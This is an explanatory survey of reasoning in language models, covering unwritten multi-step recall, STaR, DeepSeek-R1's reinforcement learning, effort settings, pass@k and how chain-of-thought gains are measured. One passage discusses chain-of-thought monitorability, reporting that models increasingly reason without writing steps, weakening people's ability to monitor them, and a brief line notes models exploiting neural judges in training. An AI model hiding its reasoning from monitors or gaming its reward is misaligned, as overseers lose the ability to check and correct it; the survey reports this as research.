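GPT-4 scored 9.7% with two facts and 3.9% with three. With four facts, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and counted any answer that included reasoning as wrong. This may have lowered the scores, and there is a small chance that hidden reasoning raised them.

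Models combine facts much more easily when they can look them up in parallel. With the question repeated, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. It was right 7.3% of the time when it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, a further step that can't begin until the sum is known. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but not enough to explain the drop.

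The number of layers doesn't seem to be what limits Opus 4.5 to two or three facts. When the prompt contained tables with all the facts, and repeated them along with the question, the model answered two- and three-step questions perfectly and more than 75% of four-step ones. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling facts from the weights, though, and recall may use more layers per fact. Filler can't add layers, so its large effect on recalled facts also suggests that the models weren't fully using the layers they had.

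These results settled a forecast from January 2023, when the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao set up a prediction market on whether, by 2026, a model could add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts.

### Taking the steps away during training

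Training can also move written steps into the layers. In a method called implicit chain of thought, a model first learns to solve problems with all the steps written out. The training examples then leave out more and more steps, until the model answers directly.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai and colleagues studied a model trained this way to multiply two four-digit numbers. The fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on four products of digits, plus any carry from the columns to its right. A model that writes only the answer has to keep track of all this internally.

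Models with two to twelve layers stayed below 1% accuracy after standard training on questions and answers, according to a summary by the UChicago Data Science Institute. The model trained with steps that were gradually removed reached 100%. Its early layers multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at particular tokens, and its later layers retrieved those needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could read the running sums from this model's hidden states, but not from those of a model with standard training.

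They then tried to get the same result without written steps. They took a two-layer model that had failed and added a second training goal, to make the running sum at each digit readable from its hidden states. Accuracy rose to 99%. Two layers were therefore enough, but standard training had not led the model to use them correctly. GPT-3's failure to halve 16 twice may have had a similar cause.

Bai and colleagues argue that models struggle to learn multiplication because it is difficult to learn to connect digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the distance comes only from writing the numbers in a line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. Under both explanations, a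 model's size is not the obstacle.

The large Qwen3 model that did badly with the names of fruits got about 90% of four-digit multiplication problems right without written steps when given ten demonstrations. The institute's summary also says that even leading systems fail at such problems, which is too strong. The models that fail are fairly small ones that learn multiplication from questions and answers alone.

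### Better pretraining

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro can do far more without writing steps than GPT-4 could, although, as far as is publicly known, nobody trained them on written steps that were gradually removed. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability with progress in pretraining. Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the model after pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also helped.

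Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens)), summed over all N tokens.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their progress.

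OpenAI measured ability without written reasoning with a time horizon, the same kind of measure Greenblatt used for the competition problems. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link and calls on other laboratories to publish the same comparison.

The link makes sense, because people often write down a conclusion without showing the steps that led to it. To predict the next word in such a text, a model has to work through the missing steps in its layers. But lower perplexity also comes with wider knowledge and more reliable recall, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether better models carry out longer chains of unwritten steps or just need fewer of them. OpenAI was interested in the ability as an imperfect proxy for how much people can learn from a model's written reasoning.

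Several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

Changes to the architecture could extend what models can do without writing. draganover points to press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Each loop adds sequential computation, which a standard transformer can add only by writing tokens, while filler adds only parallel computation.

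## From prompted reasoning to trained reasoning

Once a prompt can get a model to write useful reasoning, developers can train the model on that reasoning until it writes out its reasoning without being asked. This is how written steps became the default between 2022 and 2025. The training methods differ mainly in where the reasoning comes from and how developers choose which examples the model should learn from.

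### STaR: training on reasoning that reaches the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own training examples. Their method, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only about ten worked solutions. It runs in a loop:

1. The model gets a few demonstrations with reasoning and writes reasoning and an answer for every question in the set.
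2. A program discards every response with a wrong final answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the responses that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model attempts all the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

In this loop, the model can't learn from questions it never gets right. For these, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt and had the model write reasoning that leads to it. One demonstration contains a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct, followed by reasoning that supports that option. The researchers removed the hint before training, so the model learned the reasoning as if it had found the answer without help.

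They tested this on the small open model GPT-J.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with answers only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed GPT-J's score on GSM8K, as Wei and colleagues had found for other small models. Training GPT-J on its own successful reasoning more than tripled the score to 10.7%, which is still poor. On CommonsenseQA, the trained model almost matched a GPT-3 model 30 times its size that had been trained to answer directly.

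The program in step 2 checks only the answer, so it can accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a random guess is right a fifth of the time. When the researchers raised the temperature to collect more correct answers, more of those answers came with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The loop also requires a model that can solve some of the problems at the start. GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start the loop even on arithmetic.

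Developers can also include worked solutions in instruction tuning, alongside ordinary instructions and replies. A model trained on such examples tends to show its working when it gets a similar question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, acknowledges that such training improves performance but objects that people have to write the solutions and that a model imitating them can't discover better ways of reasoning.

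### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's responses a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Zelikman and colleagues noted that STaR approximates this, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale in o1, released in 2024. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), o1 popularised the idea of a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with details of how to train one.

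DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a model that had only been pretrained, without using any worked solutions. Each training prompt put the question into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers. The template included an instruction to put the reasoning between "think" tags and the answer between "answer" tags.

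The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and to correct use of the tags. To check accuracy, a program compared a mathematical answer with the known solution or ran code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge, because a model in training can learn to exploit such a judge's weaknesses.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses, and the training method, GRPO, compared them with one another:

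advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all use the tags properly. Counting only the accuracy reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. The same limitation led Zelikman and colleagues to add hints.

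R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A vote over several responses raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. Both length and accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens.

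In its longer responses, the model checked its work more and tried more alternative approaches. In one, it interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts the problem again. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and presented it as a strategy the model had developed by itself. But the template worked much like a trigger phrase, and the tag reward made the model follow it, so training built on reasoning that a prompt could already produce.

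R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for general use, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. Next, in a step much like STaR, DeepSeek collected the model's better responses and fine-tuned on them together with examples of writing and other tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

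### How developers train effort settings

In 2022, users who wanted more reasoning added a trigger phrase to the prompt, and those who wanted less asked for only the answer. An effort setting lets users choose from a menu instead, though the software can still send the model text that resembles an older prompt. For example, DeepSeek's instruction for maximum effort, quoted in Ronacher's post *what is reasoning*, tells the model to break the problem down and test its logic against unusual cases.

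Raschka describes two ways to train a model to respond to such text. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples that pair each effort label with a response of suitable length. Or they can include the label during reinforcement learning and charge the model for each token it writes, at a rate that depends on the label:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus (cost per token × number of tokens).

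Suppose a model can solve a kind of problem 60% of the time in 1,000 tokens, or 90% of the time in 5,000. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.0001, the short approach earns 0.5 on average and the long one 0.4, so the model learns to be brief. With a tenth of that penalty, the short approach earns 0.59 and the long one 0.85. Raschka thinks the reward for Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, probably had roughly this form. Inkling's users set effort as a number between 0 and 1.

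Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, which Raschka summarises, describes a stricter rule. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a correct response normally scores 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response that exceeds its token budget scores −1. Moonshot first trained models with generous budgets and then lowered the budgets for the other settings. It trained one model for each of three effort levels in each of three areas of work, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine.

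Training a model to be brief can make it worse at using extra length when that is allowed. To avoid this with the earlier Kimi K2.5, Moonshot alternated training periods with and without a token budget. In a test on another of its models, the method cut token use by 25% to 30% with little change in scores. He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) published a full recipe for a model with three settings, in which the medium setting halves token use and lowers performance by less than 10%. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) caution that shorter reasoning may only mean that the model stopped sooner, not that it reasoned more efficiently.

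A relative setting has an advantage over a fixed number of tokens, because users often can't tell how hard a problem is before the model attempts it. At maximum effort, a model trained with the method in *E1* adjusts the length of its reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

Qwen3's software can turn reasoning off by writing an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply, so that the model continues straight to the answer. Besides this "hard" switch, Qwen3 has a "soft" switch, which is a flag in the prompt that the model learned to follow.

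### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% has two possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or made it reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally. An average score can't distinguish the two, so researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

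To estimate it, they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts. In 56 of them all three are wrong, so pass@3 is 64/120, or about 53%.

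Averaged over several problems, pass@k can reverse a comparison between two models. Here is an invented case with two problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it no longer solves problem B at all.

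### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, which they compared before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

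The table shows what happened as they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO. Omni-MATH is the harder of the two benchmarks.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

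Most of the benefit of training came in the first 150 steps, when the range of problems the model could solve hardly changed. After that, pass@1 rose slowly while pass@256 fell. On the AIME problems, the base model solved 23 of the 30 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't, but missed four that the base model solved.

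Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. As further evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger model, did seem to add something new, since a distilled model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

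With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck, especially on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. The same was true for 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems, with one more unclear. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

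Even reading the solutions can leave doubt about whether a correct answer came from correct reasoning. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, which gives the correct difference, 1,119, and leads to the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but the model reached the right answer partly by luck. In the same solution, the model starts again after an earlier attempt gives a negative number of people, so a base model can revise its work without reinforcement learning.

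The results show that several public training methods mostly made models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. They don't show that reinforcement learning can never do more, and Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the results. A high pass@256 also doesn't make a base model as useful as a trained one, because someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 256 attempts to believe.

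### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this by raising the base model's probability for each complete solution to the fourth power and rescaling, which favoured solutions that were already likely.

This differs from lowering the temperature, which favours likely tokens one at a time, regardless of how likely the complete solutions are. Suppose a model has four possible solutions. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of 0.4, and three begin with "Since" and have a probability of 0.2 each. For simplicity, this example uses squares instead of fourth powers. Lowering the temperature squares the probability of each first word, which gives 0.16 for "Let" and 0.36 for "Since", so "Since" is more likely.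 Squaring the probabilities of complete solutions gives 0.16 for the one that begins with "Let" and 0.04 for each of the others, or 0.12 together, so "Let" is more likely.

Nobody can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximated the result by revising text. Their program picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable the two versions are. It never checks whether an answer is right. This generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

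| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
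| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, Karan and Du's method | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, reinforcement learning | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For the Qwen model, the method came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming. However, lowering the temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500, so an ordinary setting can provide much of the apparent benefit of training. The method's largest advantage over reinforcement learning, 60 points for Phi on HumanEval, is weak evidence for the method because the training had made Phi worse at programming.

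These scores are good evidence that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems that training helped with. The method can work only where the model's more likely solutions are also the better ones, which may not be true of harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 AIME problems and found little or no gain over greedy decoding, while the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Running time is less of an obstacle than it was, since *Power-SMC* (2026) reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

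*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the model before this training solved all 29, and 23.5% of its individual samples were correct. The study also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while 2,000 further steps produced a modest gain in reasoning.

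### Evidence that training can add ability

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that pass@k gives base models too much credit for lucky answers. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

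There were too many solutions to read by hand, so another language model judged them, with some manual checks. The result depends on how well that model, which has only 8 billion parameters, can spot a flawed argument. Yue and colleagues read far fewer solutions themselves but found most of them sound, which conflicts to some extent with this result.

Wen and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding only correct final answers tends to improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it receives an above-average reward and becomes more frequent. But the model has to produce some sound reasoning before a reward can strengthen it, so the proof doesn't explain how a model could learn to solve a problem it always gets wrong.

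Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. The puzzles were new, and so was the programming language for the solutions, so the model could not have seen either in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed all 100 test puzzles of one type, with 128 attempts at each.

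Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt earned the same reward of zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which produced complete solutions in fewer than 1% of attempts. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and little changed for about 450 steps. Then accuracy rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved all the test puzzles.

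This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can create an ability. The original model failed 12,800 times in a row, which puts its average chance of success below about 1 in 4,000 but doesn't prove that the chance was exactly zero. Like the hints in STaR, partial credit gave the model something to learn from before it could succeed. Training can therefore take a model beyond the problems it could solve at first, because early training can bring new solutions within reach of later training.

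The new skills were fairly narrow. In other tests, which used simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

Longer training may also extend what a model can do. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a model for much longer than usual and reported progress on puzzles where the base model had done poorly. A related report from NVIDIA, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Its single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Those figures alone don't show whether the model learned to solve new problems, because they don't include how the original model did when given many attempts. The original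 model had also already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it was not a base model like those Yue and colleagues used for mathematics.

Wen and colleagues note that most research on this kind of training uses models of up to 32 billion parameters, because larger ones cost too much to train. The leading laboratories train much larger models for longer, and the public experiments can't show how much of those models' ability comes from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

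## Measuring how much a reasoning prompt adds

The chain-of-thought gain is a model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly, in percentage points. A model that solves 80% of a set of problems after reasoning and 50% directly has a gain of 30 points. The direct score is hard to measure because many current models write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for only the answer. The direct score then includes some of the benefit of reasoning, which makes the gain look smaller than it is.

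Ariel and colleagues went through 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing had stopped the model from reasoning before its "direct" answer. In their own experiment, from November 2026, 29 open-weight models answered every question in three ways:

- **Chain of thought:** the prompt includes "Let's think step by step."
- **Requested direct answer:** the prompt asks for only the final answer, without any working, but the model can still write at length.
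- **Forced direct answer:** the researchers write the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

One question involves dividing 10 by 2/3. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters wrote 218 tokens with a chain of thought and got it right. Asked for only the final answer, it still wrote 84 tokens, beginning with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the model wrote 12 tokens and got the question wrong.

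The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). The team ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results to even out the effects of wording.

### How often models reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues count a requested answer as long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and call a model's share of long answers w. The average w was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% across models. In a further test, the prompt told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances", but they still gave long answers a third of the time.

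A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. The team had another language model check 2,525 of the requested answers for a step towards the solution. Its labels agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step, compared with 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

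The extra text greatly improved accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers with a chain of thought. Models were more likely to answer at length when a question was hard, where reasoning can help most.

In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour in six widely used models, including commercial ones. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote some reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Models reasoned less on multiple-choice questions and least on yes-or-no questions. For the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of open-ended questions answered without any other text from almost zero to about 40%. The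 instruction also lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so the text it removed had been helping the models answer correctly.

### Two gains for the same model

The most accurate model that Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, with its built-in reasoning switched off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting over requested direct answers, and 16.0 points over forced ones. The smaller figure understates how much the model relies on written reasoning. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, and every long answer that the judge read contained a reasoning step.

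A simple calculation connects the two gains. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought, F accuracy with forced answers and R accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as answers with a chain of thought, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

R = w × C + (1 − w) × F,

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w) × (C − F).

The gain over requested answers should therefore equal the gain over forced answers multiplied by the share of short answers. For Qwen4-Max, that is 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9, so the long answers explain most of the difference between the two gains.

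The table gives gains for some larger models and for the median of the 29. Each cell lists the gain over requested answers first, then the gain over forced answers.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the 29 models | 50.6 / 59.0 | 31.0 / 43.6 | 20.5 / 23.7 | 1.6 / 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 38.8 / 60.6 | 40.9 / 42.9 | 20.8 / 20.8 | 2.2 / 1.7 |
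| Mistral Large 3, 675 billion | 40.4 / 40.6 | 40.9 / 46.5 | 23.5 / 25.7 | 1.6 / 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 25.8 / 27.8 | 25.5 / 40.4 | 20.5 / 26.4 | 0.8 / 8.4 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1.4 / 6.1 | 3.3 / 15.0 | 8.0 / 16.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 |

The Qwen4-Max figures come from 100 questions per benchmark, with stricter rules on answer format, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others. Still, the table shows that large models released in 2025 and 2026 can gain 25 points or more on mathematics from written reasoning, if they don't already reason by default.

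The team used the correction to predict which of two models gains more over requested answers. On MATH-500, ranking models by their forced gains put 84 of 406 pairs in the wrong order, and the correction reduced this to 24. It worked less well on the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, it reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 83 to 48, and on BIG-Bench Hard it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

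On HotpotQA, which the team had held back to test its findings, the correction left 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it. Many answers there are long names, so a reply can run past 16 tokens without any reasoning, and only 20% of the long answers contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed most of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting also added so little on HotpotQA that small differences were enough to reorder the models.

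### Which direct answer to use

Switching between requested and forced answers changed which of two models gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. On MATH-500, the order changed even in 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both measures. Changing the prompt template had a much smaller effect, since two random templates gave the same order for 92% to 96% of pairs.

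The same problem can distort the measured effect of other prompts. When Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with only their answers before a request for a direct answer, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points. With forced answers, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The examples helped a little, but they also taught the models to reply briefly. The share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, which removed reasoning that had been raising accuracy when direct answers were requested but not forced.

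The right baseline for chain-of-thought prompting depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that will ask its model for bare answers should compare chain-of-thought prompting with requested answers, because any reasoning the model writes despite the request will also appear in use. A researcher who wants to know how much the written steps contribute needs to compare it with forced answers. Someone who would otherwise type only the question should compare it with the model's ordinary reply, which usually contains reasoning already.

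Using the wrong measure can substantially reduce the gains from prompting. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain-of-thought prompting for only a third of its models and asks the others for bare answers. On MATH-500, choosing that third by forced gains instead of requested gains lost 13.1 points per chosen model, while the best possible choice gained 56.0. The opposite mistake lost 2 to 3 points on the three main benchmarks.

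Forced answers also have a flaw, because starting a model's reply can change more than its length. One Qwen3.6 model almost never wrote out its working on MATH-500 when asked for the answer alone, yet it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Hidden reasoning in the requested answers can't explain this gap, because it would have raised the requested score. Requested answers are more sensitive to wording. Rewording the request changed which model gained more in 13% of GSM8K pairs, compared with 1% when the answers were forced.

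### Where written steps help

To find out which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched the 2024 papers of three conferences and collected 1,218 comparisons with direct answers from 110 of them. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as tracking coin flips, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. On all other tasks together, accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without.

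Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and little or no gain on commonsense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people, which is 20% too many. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is the calculation that gives 40. The team had models write the plan as a short program and then either answer at once, work through the program step by step, or pass it to an interpreter. Working through the program helped much more than just having the plan, which did not account for most of the gain on many of the datasets.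 The interpreter usually did best, as in the earlier experiments with program-of-thoughts prompting. Written steps therefore seem to help most when a problem involves a lot of calculation to keep track of. They may not help when a question merely has several parts, since Sprague and colleagues saw no overall gain on MuSiQue, where a model has to combine several facts.

Sprague and colleagues requested direct answers, although they checked that the answers came early in the replies on average. Their main conclusion also holds when direct answers are forced. Ariel and colleagues compared symbolic and language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard and found that the reasoning prompt helped more on the symbolic ones. The difference was 14.5 points when measured against requested answers and 18.2 points against forced ones, so requested answers had understated it somewhat.

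The conclusion about prompts in 2024 may not apply to models with built-in reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested such models with reasoning switched on and with little or no reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8% and 15.9%. Neither benchmark is mainly mathematical, so trained reasoning seems to help with some tasks where a trigger phrase did little. As its title indicates, the paper offers less support for making the reasoning longer still.

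### Tasks that written reasoning makes harder

People sometimes do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In a classic experiment, people who described a face were then less able to recognise it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for similar effects by testing models on six tasks where deliberation harms people's performance. They predicted that it would harm models only where the cause of the human problem also applied to models. For example, the difficulty of describing a face in words should affect both people and models, but the limits of human memory should not affect a model that has all the information in its prompt. The table shows results for GPT-4o.

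| Task | Harm predicted? | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar, given 15 examples | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Find a person's face among five similar ones | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles | Yes | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
| Decide whether two statements contradict each other | No | 53.2% | 93.9% |
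| Judge how much water makes two tilted cups spill at the same angle | No | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions | No | 80% | 87% |

The vehicle task shows how reasoning can lower accuracy. One feature matched the correct label for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique colour. The model was given the correct label after every guess, so it could have memorised each colour's label. GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With a chain of thought it stayed at about eight, probably because it kept relying on the first feature and getting the two exceptions wrong.

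The harm varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3 points on faces and did slightly better on the grammar task. The paper's largest drop, 36.3 points, comes from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o, so some of it may be due to other differences between the two models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to adapt the human experiments, which might explain why three of the tasks showed no harm. All the models date from 2024.

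Their prompts only requested direct answers, so the models may sometimes have reasoned anyway, which could hide harm as well as benefit. In the formula above, the factor of 1 − w shrinks a negative gain just as it shrinks a positive one. If a model had reasoned in half of its supposedly direct answers, the measured harm would have been about half the true harm.

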